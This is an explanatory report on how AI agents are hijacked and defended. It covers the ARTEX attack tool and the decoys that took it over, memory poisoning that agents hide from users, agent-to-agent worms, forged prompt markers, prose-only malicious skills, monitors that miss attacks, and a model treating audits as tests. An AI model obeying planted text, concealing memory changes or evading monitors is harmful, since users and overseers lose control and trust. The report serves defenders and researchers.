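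The commands in this campaign could run only where a project's own script pasted the text of an issue or comment straight into a shell, the mistake OpenAI had made with branch names in Codex. The campaign didn't use Meged's methods or need an AI agent, so a project that removed its triage agent after the August talk could still have been vulnerable. The attacker needed little information about each target, since posting to a repository is free and a failed attempt doesn't harm the sender. The same would be true of an attack on agents that share a default configuration.

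## ARTEX: attackers' agents run code planted by their targets

Criminals' agents also have insecure defaults. ARTEX is an open-source tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The user gives ARTEX a target and a goal. A planner divides the work into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with scanners, shell commands and other tools. During 2026, criminals and state-backed hackers used ARTEX against organisations without their permission. In late November, researchers showed that a target can take over the ARTEX agent attacking it.

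### A testing tool in criminal hands

Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, names the developer of ARTEX as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, and says the tool was released on GitHub in August. Other accounts say July. On 8 October the developer acknowledged that malicious actors had abused the tool but denied responsibility for their crimes. The developer removed the code from GitHub that month, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition stayed in circulation.

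In an alert published on 13 November and reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August and that their targets included finance, government, energy and healthcare. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers copied the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Others compromised a cloud backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments connected to it. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) found no evidence linking ARTEX to the series of technology outages under way in the United States when the alert came out.

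CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names four similar tools alongside ARTEX. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It says the tools let attackers work faster and try more targets, but the techniques they use and the flaws they exploit are the same. Most of its advice is therefore familiar, such as installing patches promptly and taking unnecessary systems off the internet.

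On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) called ARTEX an example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). People still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

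Neither agency says how many incidents there have been, and counts of ARTEX's control panels are a poor substitute. The FBI's November alert cites more than 1,600 panels exposed to the internet. ThreatRoundup reports a later count of 8,427, including 7,596 first seen after the developer removed the code. That count covers every panel found between 1 June and 24 November, so it may include some that were online only briefly. Some of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers.

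### Why an attacking agent is exposed

Almost everything a penetration-testing agent reads comes from strangers, whereas a coding assistant reads strangers' files only some of the time. The agent downloads files the target has left open, unpacks backups and tries any credentials it finds, and the target's owner controls all of this material. An agent that refused to touch anything suspicious would be safer, but it would miss the forgotten backups and leaked passwords it is supposed to find.

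*ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes version 0.3.15 of ARTEX, in which the main program, the worker agents and all their shell commands ran as root in one container. The container also held the operator's API key for the model, the database credentials and the key that signs logins to the control panel. Outgoing traffic was unrestricted, so hostile code running anywhere in the container could read these secrets and send them out.

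Before ARTEX existed, *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, proposed ways to mislead attackers' AI agents, expose them with bait or trap them in loops. The researchers also got an agent to run untrusted code, which could give a defender access to the attacker's machines.

### NebuSec's seven decoys

NebuSec, an AI security company in San Francisco, built seven fake web services, called ArtexPot, and sent unmodified copies of ARTEX 0.3.15 to attack them. For six of the decoys, it ran ARTEX three times with each of two models, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6, using a fresh container for every run. NebuSec got its code to run inside ARTEX's container in 33 of these 36 runs, usually in less than three minutes. The fastest took 27 seconds.

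NebuSec counted a run as a success only if ARTEX contacted NebuSec's server and four further tasks finished. Each task ran code that NebuSec wrote after the connection opened. The successes therefore show that NebuSec could run programs of its choice in the container.

| What ran the hostile code | Decoys | What the agent was trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a standard tool | 1 | Rebuild a code repository that a website seemed to have exposed |
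| Data that runs code when a program loads it | 3 | Open backups, a form field or a compiled Python file |
| A helper program supplied by the target | 3 | Use credentials that worked only through the helper |

The repository decoy produced the 27-second result. ARTEX used git-dumper, a common tool that rebuilds a repository and removes dangerous Git settings. NebuSec found a way to bypass that removal and reported it to the tool's maintainer on 28 November. A human tester who used git-dumper on the same site would also have been exposed.

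Two of the data decoys used pickle, the storage format that LangGraph's developers had switched off. The third contained a compiled Python file that didn't match the harmless-looking source code supplied with it, so reading the source wouldn't have revealed the danger.

The helper programs gave the agent a reason to take a risk, because the credentials on offer were real. According to NebuSec, the agent recognised the danger and ran the code anyway. The seventh decoy was also a helper program, and it succeeded in all eight of its runs. NebuSec was right to report this result separately, because it had designed the decoy using what it learned from the first 36 runs.

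A defender who sets up these decoys shouldn't expect to catch 92% of attacking agents, because NebuSec chose the scenarios after studying where a target's data enters ARTEX. Criminals also use modified copies of ARTEX, which may behave differently from version 0.3.15. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that the two model setups had different tasks, so the results aren't a fair comparison of the models.

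### Refusing an order and opening a file

NebuSec's more direct attacks all failed. It planted eight prompts that openly told the agent to do something. The agent downloaded seven of them but obeyed none. NebuSec also tried command injection 17 times without success.

Eight prompts are too few to show that the agent always refuses. If one in five such prompts worked, all eight would still fail about one time in six. The command-injection attempts tested the harness more than the model. ARTEX apparently avoided the mistake OpenAI made with branch names in Codex, at least in the places NebuSec tried.

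Neither result helped against the decoys, because they didn't rely on instructions that a model could refuse. The model decided only to open a backup, which is a sensible step in a penetration test, and the hostile code then ran inside the program that loaded the file. A filter for prompt injections would have had nothing to find.

A more cautious model might have declined to run the helper programs, but it would have had much less chance of avoiding the git-dumper flaw and the data decoys, which accounted for 24 of the first 36 runs. Only three runs failed overall, so at least 21 of those 24 succeeded. A security test that counted only how often the agent obeyed instructions would have given it a perfect score.

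### Baldur Security: a refusal that didn't last

The Danish consultancy Baldur Security published a separate attack on the same day as NebuSec. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes running ARTEX with another model, GLM-5.3, against Baldur's own website.

Joensen first got ARTEX to target the machine it was running on. An address under Baldur's domain pointed back to that machine, and ARTEX began building tools to scan it. This only wasted the operator's paid model usage, but it showed that ARTEX couldn't reliably tell whether a system belonged to its target.

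Joensen then baited the website's home page with what looked like an accidentally leaked login key. A note beside it mentioned a script for decrypting the key. The agent fetched and inspected the script, but the model flagged it as a possible trap and refused to run it. The model also used Baldur's published research as a reference for the attack.

Baldur changed its server to return misleading errors, so that running the script looked like ordinary troubleshooting. The server's first replies were harmless, so the model could learn little from inspecting them about what it would receive later. After several tries, the agent ran the script, which gave Joensen a command line inside ARTEX's container. Joensen found the control panel and its secrets in the same container, and writes that "ARTEX offers no sandboxing and everything is mashed together". According to Joensen, Strix, another open-source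 testing tool, keeps its control panel separate from where the agent runs commands, so this weakness isn't inherent in penetration-testing agents.

Unlike most of NebuSec's decoys, this attack depended on persuading the model. Adversa AI's disguised build steps had worked on coding agents in a similar way. Baldur documented only one successful run with one model, so the attack's success rate is unknown. But the run shows that an agent that refuses once may still comply later. Each time the agent retries, the target has another chance to change its approach, and only one attempt has to succeed.

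Neither Baldur nor NebuSec broke out of the container onto the host machine. NebuSec's code ran as root inside the container, while Baldur didn't confirm that it had root access. An intruder could still do serious harm without reaching the host, because the operator's keys were in the container.

### Café Security Research: the same weakness in the source code

Café Security Research examined ARTEX's source code without running it. According to The Hacker News, the review found that ARTEX skips its engine's approval step for every agent. ARTEX also applies its limits on permitted targets only to its own records, not to the commands its agents run, so an agent's shell command could reach a system outside those limits.

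An approval step might have stopped Baldur's script, which already looked suspicious to the model, but it would probably have been less effective against a hostile backup, since opening a backup looks like normal work. Requiring approval would also slow down criminals, who use ARTEX to attack many organisations at once.

The code review can't show how often an attack succeeds, but its findings don't depend on the choice of decoy or model. Together, the review and the two experiments provide stronger evidence against ARTEX's design than for any particular success rate.

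### Defenders' agents and the risks of striking back

Defenders who use agents to scan unfamiliar systems or software face the same risk, as the AI Now Institute's "Friendly Fire" attack showed. A company's own testing agent may also hold credentials for its internal systems, which would make it more valuable to hijack than a criminal's copy of ARTEX.

A defender might want to use decoys like NebuSec's to disable an intruder's agent or find out who is running it. But NebuSec released ArtexPot only for research and demonstration, and warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions. It designed its public decoy to collect basic information and then disconnect, without keeping access to the other machine. Arguing that the intruder chose to take the bait may not be much of a defence for someone who deliberately built it to run commands on another person's computer.

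The defender may also hit the wrong person. Joensen describes how an authorised test can reach a different company if one of the client's old web addresses now leads there. If that company had a decoy that struck back, the decoy could break into the tester's machine and expose the client's data. Retaliating later against an address seen in an attack is also risky, because the FBI notes that cloud providers reassign addresses. One that an attacker used last month may now belong to a harmless service.

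Defenders can detect ARTEX without running anything on the intruder's machine by planting canaries, which are credentials or other resources that have no real use and raise an alarm when someone touches them. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 runs of ARTEX in Amazon's cloud. The agent touched a canary in every run, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells canaries and ran the test itself, so the result needs independent confirmation. But canaries, like NebuSec's decoys, exploit the agent's readiness to try whatever it finds, and they avoid the legal problem because they only warn the defender.

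## What a hijacked agent can reach, and how the intrusion lasts and spreads

An agent usually has access well beyond the machine it runs on, as with the operator's keys in ARTEX's container. An attacker can keep part of that access after losing control of the machine.

### What the attacker inherits

An attacker who runs code through an agent gets the permissions of the agent's process, which may run under a developer's account or as root, while one who only steers the model is limited to the model's tools.

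The process can also read secrets, such as the keys that intruders took from Langflow servers. Each secret gives access to an account elsewhere, which may lead to more secrets. For example, an attacker with a token that allows changes to a project's code can often change its build pipeline too, and so reach the publishing tokens stored there.

Sometimes an attacker can use the agent's existing access to an account instead of stealing a secret. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. A click could start any of nine built-in tasks, but the assistant didn't check that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed the assistant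 to act without asking.

Finally, the attacker inherits the trust that others place in the victim and the agent. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a paper on attacks that begin with prompt injection, points out that a hijacked email assistant can write from the victim's address and in the victim's style. Other agents, including ones with more permissions, may also accept a hijacked agent's messages as ordinary work.

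### A worked example

In this fictional example, an agent helps to develop a company's web shop. It has a shell on one server, a code-hosting token for all 40 of the company's repositories, and a chat account in 25 channels. Its cloud role, a set of permissions in the company's cloud account, gives it access to 12 file stores and 3 databases. Ten of the repositories have build pipelines, each with its own publishing token. Every secret is valid for 90 days.

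The owner then limits the code-hosting token to the one repository the agent works on, removes the cloud role, and shortens the lifetime of every secret to an hour.

| What the agent has | What it opens at first | What it opens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | 1 server | 1 server |
| Code-hosting token | 40 repositories | 1 repository |
| Pipelines in those repositories | 10 publishing tokens | 1 publishing token |
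| Chat account | 25 channels | 25 channels |
| Cloud role | 15 file stores and databases | Nothing |
| Total | 91 | 28 |

Suppose an attacker copies every secret within reach, loses access to the server after ten minutes, and goes unnoticed for a week. Under the original setup, the copied secrets still open 90 of the 91 items for the whole week, compared with 27 items for at most an hour under the new setup.

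The count gives a chat channel the same weight as a customer database, so a real owner should also consider the worst an attacker could do with each item. The count still shows what to fix next, because chat channels make up 25 of the remaining 28 items and the agent probably needs only two or three of those channels.

Short token lifetimes help less while the attacker's code is still running, as in the TanStack attack. Token expiry also doesn't undo what the attacker did during that hour, such as copying customer records or publishing a tampered package.

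### Copied secrets outlive the flaw

Patching fixes the vulnerability the attacker used, and restarting the agent stops the programs that were running. Neither affects a copied token, because most services accept a valid token from whoever sends it. Cline's stolen token still worked eight days after the vulnerable triage job was gone.

An attacker can also use a stolen secret to create further access, such as a second token or a new user account, which may keep working after the owner revokes the stolen one.

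Restarting can even bring the attack back, since many agents load their saved memory and instruction files when they start.

### Poisoned memory

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in what an agent saves for later. A personal assistant's memory may last for months, unlike the instruction file that one run of Codex could leave for the next.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether a single email could poison an agent's memory without the user noticing. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, kept it out of its reply to the user, and acted on it in a later session. The researchers trained a model to write such emails by practising on their own imitation of a typical agent, then tested it on 56 new cases. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the agent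 checked the inbox on its own schedule, and in 75% when the user asked it to. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 71.4% and 48.2%.

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, seems to point the other way. The team found it difficult to get Claude Code or Codex to overwrite their own memory files with outside text, but this was an early exploration and they give no success rate. The hand-written emails that Zhang and colleagues tried for comparison also failed every time against GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, so the two results may differ mainly because Zhang and colleagues' attacker worked much harder. The studies also had different targets, and an agent may guard a file of standing instructions more closely than its notes about the user.

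In their main experiment, Gadgil and colleagues put the malicious text directly in the files. A user could do the same by accident when copying a stranger's configuration. They ran each combination of model and attack ten times. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never followed an instruction to expose a private login key, but Opus 4.7 installed an outdated package with known flaws in nine of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in eight.

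The researchers also planted two different attacks in sequence. Opus 4.7 followed the fewest instructions, 18.3% on average, but both attacks were still in its files at the end of 93.3% of the sequences. In one type of attack, it recognised the planted rule, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. That is reasonable, since a model shouldn't rewrite its user's files without permission. But if nobody answers, the rule stays in the files for the next session, which may use a weaker model.

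Two more of their results show why deleting the original text may not be enough. GPT-5.2 copied a planted instruction from a notes file into AGENTS.md, which Codex loads automatically. Haiku 4.5 followed the instruction to expose the login key in six of ten first sessions and in all ten second sessions. The researchers attribute the increase to malicious code left in the project by the first session, which made adding more look normal. That code would remain even if someone deleted the instruction.

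A poisoned agent may also appear to work normally. In November, *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) exposed agents to a false rule, removed its source and gave them an ordinary task in a new session. In one example, an imported note changes who should receive a reimbursement, and the agent later names the wrong company in an otherwise normal expense summary. When a rule from outside content had entered memory, agents followed it in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the agent and model. In about 56% of cases, they followed the rule, completed the task and did nothing that the evaluating model judged abnormal.

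The 56% covers only cases where the agent saved the rule, so it isn't the chance that such an attack succeeds from start to finish. The request in the first session to adopt a working convention also made the agent more likely to save the rule. The models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were well behind the newest ones by then.

A planted instruction can cause damage long after the attacker plants it. In a separate test with Claude Code, Wang and colleagues ran four unrelated sessions after planting the rule, and the share of cases in which the agent followed it fell by only five percentage points. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted memory that stays inactive until the user discusses a sensitive topic such as money or health, and then makes the agent leak the information.

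### Remote control and the promptware kill chain

A planted memory normally contains only the instructions the attacker originally wrote. To send new commands later, the attacker can plant an instruction to keep checking a page or message they can edit. In an October 2024 demonstration called ZombAI, a researcher planted memories that made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new commands from GitHub issues. This traffic is hard to block because many agents have legitimate reasons to visit GitHub.

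*The Promptware Kill Chain* includes ZombAI among 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. It argues that many attacks known as prompt injections now work like malware, and it calls such malicious prompts "promptware". Its "kill chain", a standard security term for the steps of an attack, has seven stages. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) names the security researcher Bruce Schneier as one of the people behind the idea.

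| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's prompt |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its safety training or other restrictions |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out which files, tools and accounts are available |
| Persistence | The text survives in memory or in a document the agent will read again |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the agent new instructions |
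| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems |
| Actions on objective | The agent does what the attacker wanted, such as leaking data or running code |

Attacks can skip stages, but command and control requires persistence. The paper reports that at least 21 of the 36 cases covered four or more stages, though the counts in its table add up to 22. None covered more than five.

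Attackers achieved remote control through prompts alone in only two cases. In several others, they used prompt injection to run code, then installed ordinary malware to keep control of the machine. Deleting the agent's memory wouldn't remove that malware.

None of the three cases from 2023 covered four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. This doesn't show that criminals' attacks are growing more elaborate at the same rate, because the authors selected prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, who had more capable agents to attack each year. The framework also leaves out attacks like the ones on Langflow's public endpoint, which didn't need a prompt.

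Schneier and coauthors advise defenders to assume that the first stage will succeed and to concentrate on stopping the later ones. This is hard to do with existing tools. In their review, they found no countermeasures aimed at reconnaissance, and only three each for command and control and for lateral movement.

### Attacks that spread between agents

A worm is an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next. In 2024, researchers demonstrated one that spread between AI email assistants by adding itself to outgoing messages. Zha and Wang's May 2026 study, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested whether a worm could also spread between agents that share a chat channel and keep files between sessions.

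The researchers used three open-source agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. All of the accounts and agents belonged to the researchers. After a single message from an ordinary account, the attack spread through a chain of three agents on each framework without further human action, and it also crossed between frameworks. Each infected agent saved a version of the attacker's text, read it again later and passed it on in its own messages.

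In one test, an infected agent without a shell influenced another agent that had one, and the second agent carried out the attacker's instructions. Removing risky tools from one agent therefore offers limited protection if that agent can message another that still has them.

The researchers then restricted permissions on one framework. Turning off messaging stopped the infection from spreading but not from lasting, and turning off file writing did the opposite. Turning off both stopped the worm but also kept the agents from doing their normal work.

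Zha and Wang tested only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small and old by the standards of 2026. The attack worked on both every time, but they don't report how many times they tried it. It might fail more often on newer models, and a worm that fails at even a moderate share of its steps may soon stop spreading. Zha and Wang also write that a worm could take over every agent within reach in minutes if the agents check their files often. They inferred this from the agents' schedules rather than observing it. They showed that such a worm can work under favourable conditions, but not how far one would spread among agents that belong to different people.

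### What logs can show

When an attacker acts through the agent, a service's log shows the right account using a valid token from the usual IP address. An attacker who copies the token and uses it elsewhere is easier to spot, because the IP address may be unfamiliar.

The harness's logs are more useful if they include what the model read before each tool call, because an investigator may then be able to trace a command back to a particular email or issue. In the email attack by Zhang and colleagues, the agent's reply concealed the change to its memory, but a full record of the session would include the tool call that made it. Finding that call is still difficult. An automatic monitor that examined complete session records missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on Claude's agent software.

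It can help to ask the agent, in the original request, to account for its actions. When the researchers told OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 to report what it had checked and done, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 68% of cases, but it rarely hid this from the user. An explanation given days later is much weaker evidence. Gadgil and colleagues caution that a model may make up its stated reason for an action afterwards.

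Some evidence, like the forged checkpoint in the LangGraph attack, is never stored, and an intruder may switch off logging, as one did on a Langflow decoy. Owners should therefore send copies of their logs to a system that the agent's account can't change.

### The order of response

An owner who suspects a hijacking should first isolate the agent by cutting its network connection, stopping its scheduled tasks and suspending its chat account, so that it can't contact the attacker or other agents. The owner should leave the machine on if possible, because switching it off destroys anything held only in its working memory.

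The next step is to copy the logs, the agent's memory and its settings before later steps change them. This is especially urgent on a build pipeline's temporary machine. But copying this evidence shouldn't delay the response for long. If an attacker is using a publishing token, the owner should revoke it immediately.

The owner should then revoke every secret the agent could read, even if no log shows that anyone took it, because reading a file often leaves no trace. Cline's experience shows why the owner must also test that the old secrets no longer work. The owner should look for accounts and keys created during the intrusion. New secrets shouldn't go onto the old machine, since the attacker may still have access to it.

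After that, someone should inspect the agent's memory, instruction files, approval rules, connected tools and scheduled tasks, preferably by comparing them with a copy from before the attack. The agent shouldn't do this itself, because reading the planted text could hijack it again. Even a careful inspection can miss something. In a test with malicious images by Wang and colleagues, the agent made the attacker's choice in six cases where their check had found no complete planted rule in its memory. If there is no trustworthy older copy, deleting the memory is safer, though the user will lose their saved preferences.

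Finally, the owner has to rebuild the machine from a clean copy, install the patch, and issue new secrets with narrower permissions. The owner also has to review any code the agent changed and warn the people who received its messages and the operators of any other agents that did. If the attacker published a package, everyone who installed it may have to do the same.

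## Which defences work and how they are tested

Some defences make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, and others limit the damage if it does. AI companies test a model's own resistance by attacking it and counting how often the attacks work. Attack success rates have fallen sharply since 2025, but a rate means little without knowing the number of attempts, the type of agent and the safeguards around the model.

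### How well models resist

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, varied greatly with the type of agent. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack the model in a restricted coding environment failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

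VentureBeat gives results for the later Opus 4.8 from Shade, an attack tool that adapts to the model and is made by the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026) gives the corresponding figure for Fable 5. Gray Swan also runs a general test of planted instructions. The table's results for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

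| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, probably with safeguards | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |
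| Opus 5 | Browser agent in Anthropic's software | 129 scenarios | 0% |

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 scenarios, which is impressive, but the model may still be vulnerable. If attacks worked in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would contain no successes about one time in 20.

OpenAI reports the share of attacks its models resist rather than the share that succeed. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), the scores OpenAI published for GPT-6 Sol in October were 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. The lower score matters more for an agent that reads web pages and email.

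*FrontierBreach*, by the AI security vendor PromptArmor, tested models from several companies on the same attacks. PromptArmor planted instructions modelled on real attacks in realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are between two and five percentage points, so Fable 5.2 probably did worse than Carbon, but the order of the two Gemini models could be due to chance.

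Other models did far worse. Attacks succeeded half the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro, up from 31.4% for the older Kimi K3, so newer models aren't always safer. Grok 4.5 had the highest rate, at 91.4%. PromptArmor set out to find attacks that work on the best models, and a product with its own safeguards may do better than the same model in this test. That may partly explain why attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time against Fable 5.2 here, but only 0.41% of the time against the earlier Fable 5 in a different test.

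A model that suspects a test could also be more careful with a planted email than it would be in a real inbox. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's own audits found signs in 43% of transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a decision. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. The audits covered general behaviour, not prompt injection, and don't show whether the model would have acted better or worse if it had not done so.

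### From one attempt to a hundred

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". The risk grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

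Repeated attack attempts aren't independent. If they were, a 4.7% success rate per attempt against Opus 4.5 would have meant a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. (The match with the 63% above is a coincidence.) Some combinations of task and attack work easily on a model and others hardly ever do, so repeating an attack that has already failed many times adds little to the chance of success.

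In an extreme case, an attack might always work against a model in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. An attacker who picked one scenario at random would have a 1% chance of success, whether they tried it once or 100 times. But an attacker who tried all 100 scenarios once would be certain to succeed. An attacker who can post to thousands of projects is in a similar position.

Attackers can also improve their attempts by learning from failures, as Baldur Security did when it changed its server's replies after ARTEX refused to run a script. A test that repeats a fixed list of attacks will miss this improvement.

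### Forged markers and malicious skills

Special markers in a prompt show the model which parts come from the system, the user or a tool. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that an attacker can put forged markers in a web page or document. The model may then mistake the attacker's text for a request from the user or for its own earlier work. The attacker doesn't have to persuade the model to break a rule, because the instructions seem to come from someone entitled to give them.

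Deng and colleagues' program, Phantom, generates many variations of these markers and searches for the most effective ones. It needs no access to the model's internal workings. On AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that CAISI also used, its attacks succeeded 79.76% of the time on average across seven closed-source agents running on models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.

The researchers then examined 942 commercial agents and found more than 70 vulnerabilities, which the vendors confirmed. Some let an attacker steal data, and others led to remote code execution. Only about 7% or 8% of the agents were affected, even if every vulnerability was in a different product, so the 79.76% isn't a forecast for commercial products in general. The confirmed flaws are still better evidence of real danger than the benchmark, because they were in products that people use.

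A filter can remove the markers from outside text before the model reads it. If it blocks only the exact originals, it has the same weakness as MS-Agent's list of forbidden commands, because Phantom can search for variations without knowing which markers a model uses.

Attackers can also hijack agents through skills, which are folders of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Users can download skills from public marketplaces, and attackers have used OpenClaw's to spread skills that stole cloud credentials. Scanners look for harmful code or suspicious commands in a skill. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that contained neither. These skills described the harmful behaviour in ordinary prose, as if it were a compliance rule, and the agent wrote the harmful code itself.

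Researchers tested malicious skills written in prose on OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex, each with three models (GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7), in 600 tasks. In the most vulnerable combinations of agent and model, the agent leaked confidential data in 77.67% of cases and ran the attacker's commands in 67.33%. Two scanners caught up to 99.81% of conventional malicious skills but none of the first set written in prose. After the researchers automatically refined the prose skills to make them more effective, the scanners caught at most a third of them.

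The study starts after the user has installed the skill, so it doesn't show how many people an attacker could persuade to install one. It also used models that were smaller or weaker than the best available, but a stronger model may not solve the problem, because an agent is supposed to follow its skills. Liu and colleagues found that models with more training in following instructions were easier to deceive this way. A defence that treats web pages and emails as untrusted would also miss the attack if it treats installed skills as the user's own instructions.

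### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

A sandbox's value depends on what is inside it and what it can connect to. It has no single success rate, because it doesn't change how often the model follows an attacker's instructions. Unit 42 showed this with two attacks on an investment assistant that could run Python in a container, neither of which required a flaw in the container. In the first, the attackers used the Python tool to read credential files in a folder that the container shared with its host machine. In the second, they obtained an access token from the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies credentials to programs running in the cloud.

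Owners should therefore store secrets outside the sandbox, in addition to confining the agent to it. A proxy like the one in OpenAI's hosted system, which adds the real secret only to approved outgoing traffic, makes the secret much harder to copy. Hostile code can still misuse any access the proxy allows.

Network limits can stop an attacker from sending stolen data out or downloading more software. They work best if the agent needs only a few fixed addresses, but a research agent needs the open web. Even a list of approved sites can leave a route out, as Claude Code's access to Hugging Face did. Fetching pages through a separate service that has no access to the agent's files would help more than a longer list of trusted sites, provided the agent can't put stolen data in the addresses it requests.

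Narrow, short-lived tokens limit what an attacker can open and for how long, as in the fictional web shop. The main drawbacks are extra setup and the occasional job that fails because it lacks a permission. Restricting an agent's tools involves a similar trade-off. Isbarov and colleagues found that it stopped credential theft but broke a legitimate task.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the power to act

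CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads outside content but has no tools and can only return information to that program. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the delivery date from a supplier's email into the calendar. Text planted in the email could change the date, but it couldn't add a step that forwards the inbox to a stranger, because the program was complete before either model read the email. If the program did include sending a message, the policy could block sending it to an address that came from the email. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, since permission is attached to each piece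 of information instead of to the agent as a whole.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL, tested with GPT-5.1, stopped 54.8% of 126 attacks. With it, the agent completed 77.0% of its tasks, compared with 98.4% without a defence. To use CaMeL, developers also have to rebuild the part of the harness that runs tools.

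The test's design may partly explain why CaMeL, a design with provable limits, stopped barely half of the 126 attacks. In 15 of them, the malicious instruction was in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts. The agent also worked through shell commands, and a system that checks whole tool calls probably can't follow the data inside a command. The researchers built this test to evaluate a competing defence of their own, so it would be unfair to judge CaMeL on this result alone.

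Meta's "Rule of Two", also from 2025, applies a similar idea without special software. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities in one session: reading untrusted content, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent.

Cline's triage job broke this rule because it read strangers' issue titles, could reach publishing tokens through the shared cache, and had a shell. OpenAI's job for finding duplicate issues shows how an owner can break the rule by accident. The run that read strangers' text had no token, but it shared a folder with the run that had one. An owner therefore has to consider everything that passes between two agents as well as what each can do.

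A rule like this has no measured success rate, because the result depends on how carefully people apply it. An agent that only labels issues can follow it and still do its job, but an email assistant would lose features its users want, since they expect it to read strangers' messages, search old ones and send replies. An agent with only two of the abilities can still cause harm. For example, one that reads strangers' text and posts public reviews can publish a false review without access to private data.

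### Watching the agent from the kernel

Kashyap and colleagues developed Argus, a defence that works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, so Argus can observe these actions whatever model the agent uses and however the attacker words the planted text. It attaches to a running agent without changes to the agent's code.

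Argus takes the user's task only from what the user typed, so a web page can't add permissions. It lets the agent read most files and edit its working folder without delay. It pauses any action that would send data over the network, change files elsewhere, delete files that existed before the session or interfere with other programs, unless the user's request or the owner's settings clearly allow it. A second, smaller language model then checks whether the task requires the paused action.

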